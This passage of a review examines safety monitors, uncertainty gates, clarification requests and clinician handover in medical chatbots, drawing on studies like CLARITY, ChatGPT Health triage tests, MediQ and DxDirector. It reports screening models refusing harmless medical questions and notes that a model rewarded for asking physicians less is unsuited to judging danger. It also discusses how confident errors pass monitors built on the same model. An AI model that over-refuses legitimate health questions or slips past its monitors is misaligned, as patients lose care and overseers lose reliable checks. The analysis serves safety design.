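The individual checks are weaker than the overall design. The program assesses risk by looking for keywords, so "medication" makes a question high-risk and "die" puts it in the top category. Someone who has just been diagnosed and asks "Will I die?" therefore goes to the rule-based chatbot, which works well if UNAIDS has answered that question but is rather cruel if the reply is a non-answer. "I've stopped taking my tablets" would count as high-risk only if the developers had listed one of its words. The fourth check compares the general meaning of two texts, so it can rate sentences as very similar when they differ only by a "not". If UNAIDS has not covered a question,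 there is no reference answer to compare with the draft, and the program treats the draft as correct.

Aydin and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and leave extensive user testing for later.

### What CLARITY's detector catches

CLARITY, a Russian system that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a specialist, has had a much larger trial. A fixed set of states, such as collecting symptoms or handling an emergency, controls the conversation, and a language model generates much of the text (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025, *CLARITY*).

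An emergency detector reads the whole chat so far. It computes a score from the words used, a list of critical words and the language model's classification of the condition as critical or not, and raises an alert when the score exceeds 0.11. The developers trained it on 2,114 medical dialogues and tested it on 682 others that three physicians had each labelled. It detected 49% of the emergencies (recall) and raised false alarms for 2% of the non-emergencies, and 72% of its alerts were correct (precision).

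The practical effect of the detector's recall and false-positive rate depends on how common emergencies are. About 7% of conversations in CLARITY's setting were critical, but a symptom checker open to the public might have a smaller share. The table applies both rates to 1,000 users in each case.

| | 10 emergencies per 1,000 | 70 emergencies per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 5 | 34 |
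| Emergencies missed | 5 | 36 |
| False alarms | 20 | 19 |
| Alerts that are real | 1 in 5 | about 2 in 3 |

With 70 emergencies, the share of real alerts is close to the reported 72%, with a small difference because the false-positive rate was rounded. With 10 emergencies, only one alert in five is real, although the detector itself hasn't changed. A developer therefore can't assume that the reported 72% precision will hold where emergencies are rarer.

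The absence of an alert is not very reassuring either. In the first column, five of the 975 users who get no alert have an emergency, an average risk of about 0.5%, compared with 1% before screening by the detector.

The detector misses half of the emergencies because of a deliberate choice to limit false alarms. Every alert goes to an on-call physician, who may send an ambulance, so the clinicians involved asked for a false-positive rate below 2%. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say that a higher recall would double the number of alerts and overwhelm the staff. As a backstop, every user gets a questionnaire about red-flag symptoms. It may well catch many of the emergencies that the detector misses, but the researchers don't report how many, and the safety of the system depends heavily on that number.

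TRACE catches a larger share of emergencies than CLARITY but raises more false alarms. It caught 81% of emergencies in its test, and its false-positive rate works out at about 26%. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 users had emergencies, TRACE would catch eight of them and raise nearly 260 false alarms. The two tests used different patients and different definitions of an emergency, so they don't show which program is better. Noora Health can tolerate more false alarms because its nurses already answer the messages, whereas a CLARITY alert calls in a doctor who would otherwise not be involved.

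The CLARITY team plans to add a second stage. The detector would use a lower limit of 0.05 to catch more emergencies, and the language model would then judge each alert three times and dismiss it unless it judged the alert real at least twice. This could remove many false alarms, but the second stage can only dismiss alerts, so the system would still miss any emergency that the language model consistently misjudges.

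CLARITY's main pilot covered 55,856 conversations on a national telehealth platform, and 54.7% of them ended with possible diagnoses and a referral. The system identified 7.4% of cases as urgent, which Shaposhnikov and colleagues find encouraging because it resembles figures from emergency departments. But a similar rate doesn't show that the system flagged the right people. Nobody tracked what later happened to the patients, so the pilot shows that the system can run at this scale but not how many emergencies it missed. In a smaller first pilot, 31% of users said the system had asked too few questions, and a detector can't react to a symptom that the user never mentions.

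### Where a monitor goes when one model does everything

A single large language model produces no labelled intent for a monitor to inspect, so developers put monitors around it.

Rules and risk classifiers need only the user's message, so they can run first. The health assistant in *ECHO* (2026) checks each message against fixed patterns in under a millisecond. If the message explicitly describes a crisis, the program shows the patient's emergency contacts and does not send the message to the language model. Messages that pass go to a separate classifier, which sorts them into nine categories, including acute medical risk, and labels them safe or unsafe. This second step is meant to catch dangerous messages that contain no obviously alarming words.

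Other monitors run alongside the conversation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a small model to scan active conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and direct users to support. A monitor can also change how the main model responds. Anthropic describes classifiers that steer Claude's reply in real time, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer on an answer. The user still gets a reply in both cases, an advantage over blocking the message.

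An uncertainty gate has to come later, because it measures something the model produces, such as token probabilities or several sampled answers. It can then hold back the draft reply. Rules can also be applied to the draft. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two trainee clinical psychologists wrote four checks for a mental health chatbot's replies, covering crisis resources, referrals, advice on medication and whether the reply reinforces something harmful. The paper compares a layer that applies these checks with a language model that judges each reply against the same rule text. Both used the same underlying model but applied the rules differently, so giving a model a list of rules does not guarantee that it will apply them as a step-by-step check would.

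Another option, shown in TRACE, is to use the language model only to extract symptoms. This restores the inspection point that a pipeline has, but it makes the agent much less flexible.

A monitor that checks one message at a time will miss danger that builds up over several, wherever it sits. "I've taken the rest of them" looks harmless unless the monitor also has the user's messages from ten minutes earlier. To address this, OpenAI uses a separate model to write short summaries of earlier safety-relevant context, which ChatGPT uses when there is a serious safety concern.

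### Confident errors pass straight through

The most serious limit of any uncertainty gate, including the York monitor, is that it lets through wrong answers given with high confidence. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked them how soon each person needed care and how confident they were in their answer. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They rated their confidence "high" in all 23, so a gate that accepted high-confidence answers would have stopped none of them.

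The gate would have stopped few other answers, because 95.6% of all the ratings were high. A finer signal, such as agreement between repeated samples, might have identified the errors better, but the study didn't test one. Under-triage was also much less common than over-triage. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent.

The problem also affects measures of certainty other than stated confidence. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that language models gave even though they had learned the correct one. Between 9% and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. A stricter limit would not solve this, because it would also stop the many correct answers that had low certainty.

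### Asking the same model to check itself

Adding a second monitor can reduce the number of missed emergencies, but how much depends on whether the two monitors fail on the same cases. Suppose each misses 20% of emergencies, and the agent reacts if either raises an alert. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of emergencies (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same cases, the figure stays at 20% and the second monitor adds only false alarms.

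Monitors built on the same language model as the agent are probably closer to the second case. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some high-certainty errors are systematic: the same false answers recur in different settings. A fresh copy of the model may therefore approve an answer it should have caught. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, but special instructions or training for one narrow task may make their errors differ from the main model's.

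A test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how a model and its monitor could miss the same emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) described a worsening asthma attack in which the patient's carbon dioxide level was starting to rise. In 28 of 32 responses, the model recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. One of its answers described the raised level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but added that it did not prove respiratory failure. A second copy of the model, used as a monitor, could easily follow the same reasoning and approve the answer. A fixed rule that treats a rising carbon dioxide level in an asthma attack as an emergency would apply regardless of that reasoning.

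The test may exaggerate how often this happens. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the model had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. This objection applies more to the error rate than to the risk of having a model check its own reasoning.

A more independent check can be simple. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested one on 20 fictional medical cases, in which a language model sometimes gave a confident diagnosis with no laboratory results. The check was a hand-written scoring rule that looked for eight objective facts in each case. If any were missing, it calculated the lowest and highest possible scores. One case had a possible range of 3 to 8, so the rule did not support a definite diagnosis. Another had a range of 7 to 9, and because even the lowest score meant high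 risk, the missing fact did not matter. The rule flagged all three overconfident diagnoses, including one that a human reviewer had missed, with no false alarms. Twenty cases prove very little, especially as the researchers had calibrated the rule first, but the principle would carry over to a symptom checker. The checker could keep a report of abdominal pain open until the user has answered questions about fever and pregnancy, however confident the model's diagnosis is.

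Separate monitors also miss some dangers. ChatGPT Health, for example, has a banner that offers help to people in crisis. For a patient who reported suicidal thoughts and had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger. In a wider set of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four, and less reliably for patients who had thought of a method than for one who had not. Tests using only short, plain messages would have missed the failure caused by adding the blood test results.

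### Who gets turned away

Making a monitor stricter reduces the misses but blocks more legitimate questions. The message-screening models in *PGuard* (2026) stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries in real-world traffic. At a rate of 5%, a service with Noora Health's message volume would block 2,500 messages a month.

Blocked messages are unlikely to be a random sample. When Aydin and colleagues ran the 47 UNAIDS questions and answers through Granite Guardian, IBM's model for detecting harmful content, it flagged four. One was a question about whether two people with HIV can safely have unprotected sex with each other. HIV chatbots are built to answer such questions, and someone who is refused may not ask a doctor instead. An uncertainty gate, by contrast, stops sentences that are unlike the training data, so it will probably stop more messages from people who are writing in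 a second language or are too ill to write clearly.

The harm depends on what the user sees next. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested four screening models on high-risk medical queries and found that they prevented some failures but often reduced helpfulness. They argue that a generic refusal is not enough when the user needs safe medical advice. "I can't help with that" doesn't help a person with chest pain, but a short message with the emergency number and a way to reach a human is useful even if the monitor was wrong. A monitor can therefore be stricter when its response is mild. It can often send a message to a slower model or add a line of safety advice because these steps cause little disruption, but it can't alert an on-call doctor as often.

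### Confirming before acting

A confirmation prompt avoids some of this trade-off. The agent states its interpretation and asks whether that is correct before acting. For ambiguous messages, Aftab recommends that the user answer such a prompt before the bot opens a questionnaire. If the York symptom checker had used one, the user who typed "1" for abdominal pain would have seen "You want to report flashing lights in your eyes. Is that right?" and could have said no. An insulin-dose agent could read back the patient's weight with its unit.

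Because the user does the checking, a confirmation can catch a misreading that the model was sure about, but only if the agent asks even when it is confident, not just when a message looks ambiguous. Confirming everything would be tedious, and people who have pressed "yes" several times may well press it again without reading. A reasonable compromise is to confirm the few interpretations that determine the course of the conversation, such as the main complaint.

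Users can confirm only what they know, such as their symptoms, not their cause. The program can also misread a typed reply to the prompt, much as Aftab's symptom checker took a new request for a "yes". Two buttons, plus a third for "neither of these", would be safer.

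## Does asking the user to rephrase resolve the doubt?

A user who types "My arm's gone dead again" into a symptom checker could mean that the arm is tingling or that it is too weak to lift, and "again" could mean for the second time today or on and off for months. Sudden weakness in one arm can be a sign of a stroke, whereas tingling that comes and goes for months is usually less urgent. The agent can ask about the message in five ways.

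| Way of asking | What the agent might write | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | "Could you say that again?" | Noise or a typing error garbled the message |
| Rephrase | "Could you put that another way?" | The agent doesn't know the user's words |
| Confirm a guess | "You want to report numbness in your arm. Is that right?" | The agent's best guess is probably right |
| Choose from options | "Is your arm tingling, weak, painful, or none of these?" | The message has only a few likely meanings |
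| Clarification question | "Can you lift the arm above your head?" | The agent knows which fact is missing |

A request to repeat or rephrase leaves the user to do most of the clarifying. "My arm's gone dead again" is clear to the person who wrote it, so they may just write "it's dead, I can't feel it properly". That makes numbness more likely but doesn't rule out weakness. With the clarification question, the agent asks about weakness directly, but it first has to work out that weakness is the symptom to ask about. With any of the five, the agent can add a warning to call an ambulance if the arm has suddenly become weak, so that a person having a stroke doesn't lose time clarifying their message.

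### Rasa's two-stage fallback

Rasa, the toolkit that Aftab used for the symptom checker, has a ready-made sequence that combines confirming and rephrasing. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* describes these steps:

1. If no intent reaches the confidence limit (0.7 in the example), the program asks the user to confirm its best guess.
2. If the user says yes, the conversation continues as if the program had been confident from the start. If the user says no, the program asks them to rephrase.
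3. If the new message scores above the limit, the program acts on it. If not, it asks the user to confirm its new best guess.
4. If the user says no again, the program triggers an "ultimate fallback", such as a handover to a human.

The program asks for a rephrasing only once, to avoid what Rasa calls "mindless repetitions". Microsoft's *Design graceful fallbacks and handoffs* similarly recommends at most two fallback questions per session before directing the user elsewhere.

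This sequence would probably have helped the user who typed "1" for abdominal pain. Aftab's bot gave flashing lights a probability of 0.51, so with a limit of 0.7 it would have asked whether the user meant flashing lights. The user would have said no and then typed something like "stomach pain". The user with eye discomfort might have rejected two wrong guesses and reached the ultimate fallback, which is the right result for a complaint the bot doesn't cover. But if their second description had scored above 0.7 for the wrong intent, the bot would have opened the wrong questionnaire, because it asks for confirmation only of guesses that score below the limit.

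By default, the ultimate fallback sends a stock message, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you", rather than handing the user over to a person. It then resets the conversation as if the failed turns had never happened, so that they don't confuse the program's later predictions. This is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but in a symptom checker the deleted turns may contain the only mention of a numb or weak arm. Rasa's sample handover code passes the conversation record to a person before the reset, and developers of health chatbots would be wise to do the same.

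Rasa has since put the open-source toolkit into maintenance mode, but the sequence is simple enough to rebuild in other software.

### Which requests work, and which ones people like

The conference-room experiment by Bohus and Rudnicky is still one of the clearest comparisons of what a system can do after a non-understanding, when it fails to understand a caller. For half of the experiment, the system picked one of ten strategies at random after each non-understanding. The researchers counted a recovery when the system correctly understood the caller's next turn. The table shows seven of the ten strategies.

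| What the system did | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Gave a long help message with sample answers | 58.5% |
| Gave a short list of sample answers | 56.5% |
| Asked its own question again | 49.2% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

Asking callers to rephrase worked about half the time. Most strategies came up only 60 to 70 times, so small differences in the table mean little, but rephrasing did significantly better than repeating.

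The new wording doesn't seem to explain this. Bohus and Rudnicky grouped replies by what callers actually did, and found that the system did not understand rephrased replies significantly more often than repeated ones. It did best when callers said something different in content, usually because it had asked them a different question. One failure makes another more likely, because the caller gets frustrated and the system still has trouble with the same kind of answer. A new question avoids both problems. Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander (2012), in *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System*, tested recovery strategies on a robot tour guide and found that moving the conversation on also seemed to make it more enjoyable.

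A symptom checker can't always skip a question, as a room-booking system can when a caller doesn't say whether they want a large room. If a patient reports a dead arm, the checker needs an answer about weakness. But it can make the question easier. The room-booking system sometimes replaced "How can I help you?" with a question about the day, and a symptom checker could similarly replace "What is the problem?" with "Which part of your body is affected?"

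The best request also depends on why the agent failed. In the other half of the experiment, a human who could hear the callers chose the strategy. Asking callers to repeat worked 53.0% of the time instead of 33.7%, presumably because the human used it after noise such as a slammed door and not when the caller had used a word the system didn't know. The share of successful bookings rose from 31.6% to 57.4% among non-native speakers and stayed at 85.2% among native speakers. An automated agent can't hear the difference as well as this human could, so we shouldn't expect a program to match these figures.

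In about 17% of the non-understandings, the system had interpreted the caller correctly but rejected the interpretation because its confidence was too low. Asking these callers to rephrase discards a correct interpretation, whereas asking them to confirm it would need only a "yes". Still, asking callers to rephrase was usually better than acting on a wrong guess. In a statistical model of the calls, such misunderstandings reduced the chance of a successful booking about 2.2 times as much as non-understandings did.

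These results come from noisy telephone speech, and typing removes one of the main reasons for asking people to repeat themselves. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied text chats. They showed 203 people pairs of scripted conversations and asked which chatbot they preferred, but did not measure recovery. In one script, the user wants to add their daughter to a credit card, and the bot misinterprets this as a request to add a new card.

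The participants liked a list of options best, because it saved typing and showed them what the bot could do. Some also appreciated having "none of the above" as an option. A message that pointed out which words the bot had not understood ranked second. That would not help with "My arm's gone dead again", where the words are all familiar but have several meanings. Handing over to a human ranked last when the bot's repair worked and second when it failed, so people seem happy to let a bot try once.

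The scripts used the same second message from the user after every repair, so this study couldn't show whether some repairs help people write a better message. Offering options also has a risk that matters more in medicine than in banking. A person in a hurry may choose the closest item on the list, and the agent will then record a clear answer to a question that the patient couldn't answer properly. Combining several kinds of request may help. *System and user strategies to repair conversational breakdowns of spoken dialogue*, a 2024 review, reports that combinations work better than any single strategy, but that differences in methods and terms make the studies hard to compare.

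### Asking when the model is unsure

A developer can train an agent on conversations between people so that it asks clarification questions when a person would, or let it ask when its own uncertainty is high. Testoni and Fernández (2024) compared these approaches in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, using a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other tries to draw it. A small neural network did the drawing. It asked a question such as "what size is the tree?" when the entropy of its prediction for an object's size (small, medium or large) was above a limit, and then received the correct answer.

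| When the network asked | Objects drawn at the correct size |
|---|---|
| Never | 76.9% |
| Where human players had asked about size | 77.3% |
| Where a model trained on human questions would ask | 80.1% |
| When its own entropy was above a high limit | 82.4% |
| When its own entropy was above a low limit | 87.3% |

The network asked about one question per game with the high limit and about 3.5 with the low limit. With the high limit, it was more accurate than the version trained on human questions, even though that version asked more questions (1.5 per game). The gain for the whole drawing was small, from 3.31 to 3.40 on a five-point scale, partly because the questions covered only size.

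Human questions were a poor guide because people didn't ask consistently. Of 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned an object without its size, only about 6% led to a question about size. Some players guessed, and others may have expected to hear more later. Doctors also differ in what they ask, and they can see the patient. An agent trained to copy their questions might not ask about something a doctor would notice by looking, such as a drooping face.

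In this game, every answer was correct and came straight from the picture. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a consultation by turning exam questions and skin cases into interviews between two programs. The "patient" had the full medical record, while the "expert" saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could ask for more information before choosing a diagnosis or treatment from a list.

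The models never asked a question unless the researchers gave them the option, and having the option made them less accurate. On the exam cases, GPT-3.5 got 45.6% right from the opening information alone, 42.2% when it could also ask questions, and 55.8% with the full record.

In most conversations, the models still asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for information that wasn't in the record. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest of each conversation as a paragraph. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, above its score when it asked no questions. The answers had been useful, but the failed exchanges made them harder for the model to use, so a failed question can lower accuracy even if the user doesn't mind being asked.

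The best version had a separate step to decide whether to ask. Before each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times and asked a question if the average rating was too low. This closed about half of the gap between having only the opening information and having the full record. Writing out the reasoning mainly improved the questions, not their timing. In one case, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine.

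The models in this experiment are old, but newer ones can also ask too much, as Qwen 3.8 did in Yang and Wu's comparison. *ALFA* (2025) has since trained models to ask better clinical questions and tested them in MediQ, keeping the other steps fixed so that any change in accuracy comes from the questions. *KnowGuard* (2025) uses a medical knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts, to look for missing evidence before the model decides whether to answer. It also drops the multiple-choice format, because real patients don't provide a short list of possible answers.

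### Finding the words to ask about

High entropy shows that something is unclear, but not which word the agent should ask about. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) developed a method called ShaQ to find the source of the uncertainty. A language model first marks the ambiguous phrases in a message and writes several possible meanings for each. ShaQ then collects answers for every combination of meanings, groups equivalent answers, and calculates how much fixing the meaning of each phrase reduces the entropy.

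The total entropy of the answer Y to a message x has two parts:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

C stands for the meanings of all the ambiguous phrases. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would disappear, on average, if the user explained what they meant. The second is what would remain.

In an invented case, the answer is either "emergency" or "routine", and the four combinations of meanings are equally likely. If the arm is weak, the model always answers "emergency". If it has been tingling on and off for months, the model always answers "routine". If it has tingled twice today, the model gives each answer half the time.

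| What the agent has clarified | Average entropy of the answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 |
| "again" | 0.63 |
| "gone dead" | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The value of clarifying a phrase depends on which phrases have already been clarified. Clarifying "gone dead" first lowers the entropy from 0.66 to 0.28, while clarifying it second lowers it from 0.63 to 0.17. ShaQ averages these reductions over all possible orders. The average, known as the Shapley value, is 0.42 for "gone dead" and 0.07 for "again", so the agent should ask about "gone dead". The two values add up to 0.49, which is all the uncertainty the user could remove by explaining the message. The other 0.17 is the model's own uncertainty about an arm that has tingled twice today.

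The method needs many calls to a language model, because each extra ambiguous phrase multiplies the number of combinations. It also ranks only phrases that are in the message, so it can't mark a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned, such as slurred speech.

Lee and colleagues also ran the method on simulated interviews between doctors and patients. In one, it picked out "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor then asked whether the phlegm had blood in it. This is encouraging, but they report only examples from these interviews, not how often the method finds the right phrase.

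### Does the answer lower the entropy?

Clarification lowers entropy on average, but a particular answer may raise it, so Aftab's untested expectation of a drop can't always be right. If the user with the dead arm explains that "again" means on and off for months, the entropy rises from 0.66 to 0.69, because the model is now split evenly between "emergency" and "routine".

Even an average fall in entropy is guaranteed only if the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and a language model's may not be. Lee and colleagues measured the change in entropy on ambiguous general-knowledge questions, using a language model to play the user and rewrite each question after receiving feedback about the uncertainty. With feedback from ShaQ, the average entropy fell by 0.039, from about 0.375 to 0.337. With a single semantic entropy score for the whole question, it fell by 0.033. With feedback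 from two other methods, it rose slightly. The changes are small, and neither the questions nor the simulated user involved medicine, but the experiment comes closer to testing Aftab's claim than anything in the thesis.

Results were better in the drawing game, where the network's expected calibration error halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, when Testoni and Fernández let it ask about size. Its stated probabilities became more trustworthy, which is arguably more useful to a safety monitor than lower entropy.

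Lower entropy can even be a bad sign. Suppose the user with eye discomfort rephrases their complaint, fails again, and notices that the bot seems to recognise "flashing lights". If they type that to get past the question, the entropy drops to almost nothing, but the record is wrong. The request to rephrase has turned a non-understanding into a misunderstanding, which is more dangerous. To test the claim properly, a developer would have to check whether the second interpretation is correct as well as whether the entropy has fallen.

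### What patients leave out

In all these experiments except the room-booking one, either the answers were perfect or a program gave them. People are less helpful, as Bean, Payne and colleagues found in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

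Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. These participants were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

Part of the problem was that users left out details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question. In one gallstones case, the user never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which might have pointed to the cause.

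A request to rephrase probably would not have helped, because "I have bad stomach pain" and "my tummy really hurts" leave out the same facts. The scenario gave participants those facts, so they could have said where the pain was if asked, but they didn't know that the location mattered. Doctors interview patients to draw out such details, and a patient-facing agent needs the same skill.

Better questions would not have solved everything. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. The models are also from 2024, and the participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too distressed to answer questions.

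When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' scores on each scenario had no relationship to how well people did on it. MediQ also uses a simulated patient, which looks up the answer to every question in a complete record, so it probably makes asking look more effective than it would be in practice.

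People may also leave before the agent gets to the right question. Bohus and Rudnicky estimated that when non-understandings rose from 10% to 30% of turns, a caller's chance of booking a room fell from 90% to 52%. Their callers were volunteers paid for each successful booking, so they had more reason to persist than a worried patient who could pick up a telephone instead. But patients don't necessarily object to being asked questions, and some users in CLARITY's first pilot wanted more of them. Patients would probably see a new question about their symptom as progress, but take a second request to rephrase as a sign that the agent isn't working.

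### The same symptoms in other words

Asking the user to rephrase also relies on the agent treating two descriptions of the same symptoms alike. Bean and colleagues report two conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

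Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in response to very similar messages, but only the user who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. The model should have treated the other message as worrying too, or at least asked how the headache started. The pair is therefore better evidence that models should ask clarifying questions than that they are sensitive to wording.

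Other conversations in the study show how extra words can mislead a model. In two of them, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two more, it fixated on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Normal blood test results had a similar effect on ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. But all of these messages changed the information as well as the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would have to change only the phrasing and check whether the recommended level of care changed.

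The experiment with probes on medical statements comes closer, because it showed that the best cut-off can depend on writing style. It tested a signal of correctness, not triage advice, but it raises the possibility that a rephrased message might pass the monitor because its style suits the cut-off, even though the user has added nothing that makes the interpretation safer.

In Rasa's sequence, a successful rephrasing replaces the original message. A symptom checker could keep both and compare them. If a user writes "My arm's gone dead again", which may mean weakness, and rephrases it as "I've got pins and needles", which suggests only tingling, the agent still has a reason to ask whether the user can lift the arm.

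## When and how should the agent hand over to a clinician?

Suppose the user with the dead arm never says whether they can lift it. Asking a third time probably won't help, and a possible stroke is too serious to leave unresolved, so a person should take over. But "handing over to a clinician" can mean four different things, with very different consequences for the patient.

### Four kinds of handover

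| Kind | What happens next | Who is responsible in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Live transfer | A clinician joins while the user is still in the conversation | The service that runs the agent, until the clinician accepts the case |
| Later call back | The user leaves, and a clinician contacts them afterwards | The service, until a clinician takes the case |
| Review before release | A clinician approves or changes the agent's advice before the user sees it | The service until a clinician opens the case, then that clinician |
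| Advice to seek care | The agent tells the user to see a doctor or call an ambulance | The service answers for the advice, but the user has to act on it |

The right-hand column describes a sensible arrangement, not the law, which differs between countries. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* that regulatory frameworks around the world require a licensed professional to remain accountable for safety-critical decisions about patients. That principle settles who is accountable for a diagnosis, but it is less clear about who is responsible during the minutes or hours between the agent's alert and a clinician's first look at the case. The safest rule is that responsibility moves only when a named clinician accepts the case, because a clinician who has been sent an alert may be asleep or busy with someone else.

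Advising a user to seek care is not strictly a handover, because no human receives the case. It is still the best first step for a stroke, because a clinician on chat could do little more than tell the user to call an ambulance. The agent can also alert a clinician, who can then check that the user called.

Existing services combine these options in different ways. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent supervised by a general practitioner (GP), who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can stop the conversation to take over. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India that sends a question to several nurse-midwives only when its knowledge base has no answer, then combines their replies. The chatbot in *CataractBot* (2024), built for eye surgery patients, answers first and asks a doctor to check afterwards. This order is fine for a question about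 coffee before surgery, but riskier for advice that a patient might act on straight away.

### What should trigger a handover

High uncertainty alone is a weak reason to call a clinician, since a question about wifi can cause it. It becomes a good reason when one possible meaning of the patient's message is dangerous, as with the arm. A red flag should trigger a handover or emergency advice no matter how sure the agent is.

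Commercial systems usually hand over after repeated failed attempts to clear up a misunderstanding. Rasa's sequence stops after the user has rejected two guesses, and the old rule for telephone systems allowed three non-understandings in a row. A symptom checker could vary the limit with what is at stake. One unanswered question about a weak arm is enough reason to hand over, but the limit can be higher for ordering a repeat prescription, where three failed attempts are only annoying.

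Users can also ask for a human. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied an automated telephone directory at Microsoft in which 25% of callers pressed a key to reach a receptionist. The system transferred only 18% under its own rules, and another 13% hung up. A patient shouldn't have to justify asking for a human, though the agent can reasonably ask for the main symptom first so that urgent cases go to the front of the queue.

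The hang-ups suggest that the agent should also hand over when someone mentions chest pain and then stops replying, because it can't tell whether they have lost interest or collapsed. If the service has the person's phone number, a clinician should call.

### What must travel with the case

*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024), a report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes what can go wrong. A patient worried about a skin problem mentioned a history of skin cancer in an online form. A GP telephoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected. While waiting, the patient sent a second form describing signs of a more aggressive cancer, but left out the history. Administrative staff assumed that the patient was already under follow-up and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later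 a GP made an urgent referral, and the patient needed complex surgery.

No conversational agent was involved, but an agent that passes on only the current conversation would lose the history in the same way. The handover needs to include earlier contacts and the relevant parts of the medical record, and it has to reach the right patient's record. HSSIB saw several requests that staff had manually copied into the wrong patient's notes.

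The clinician also needs the patient's own words, because a summary can leave out important details. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, one AI-written note omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor who saw only the note would have had no reason to question that reasoning.

Clinicians often structure a handover as SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. An invented SBAR card for the user with the dead arm might look like this:

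| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | Possible weakness in one arm. User wrote "My arm's gone dead again" at 14:02 and "I've got pins and needles" at 14:04. |
| Background | Aged 67, with high blood pressure. No earlier contact about this symptom. |
| Assessment | Agent can't tell numbness from weakness. User has not answered whether they can lift the arm. Agent has not asked about face or speech. |
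| Recommendation | Telephone now. At 14:05 the agent told the user to call an ambulance if the arm had suddenly become weak. Number and address attached. |

The assessment lists what the agent has not found out. Otherwise, a clinician could easily assume the patient's speech was normal because the card doesn't mention slurred speech. The card also records what the agent has already told the user, so the clinician doesn't contradict it by accident. The full transcript should be one click away, including any failed turns that the program would otherwise delete.

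### How DxDirector escalates

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed escalation procedures. Its language model, DxDirector-7B, runs a diagnosis from the first complaint to the conclusion and asks physicians only for what a program can't do, such as physical examinations and blood tests.

Its training discouraged it from asking for much. A correct diagnosis earned a reward of 10/γ, where γ is the number of requests for a physician's help, and a wrong one earned nothing. Two requests on the way to a correct diagnosis therefore gave a reward of 5, and five requests gave a reward of 2. This saves physicians' time, but it would be unwise to rely on the same model to decide when a patient is in danger. Xu and colleagues gave that job to a separate supervisor, GPT-4o, which works through these steps:

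1. The supervisor receives each step of the diagnosis, including any test results that physicians have entered. A search program finds the ten most relevant entries in a list of high-risk situations, such as shock, sepsis, very high potassium and suicidal thoughts.
2. The supervisor compares the case with those entries and grades it green or red.
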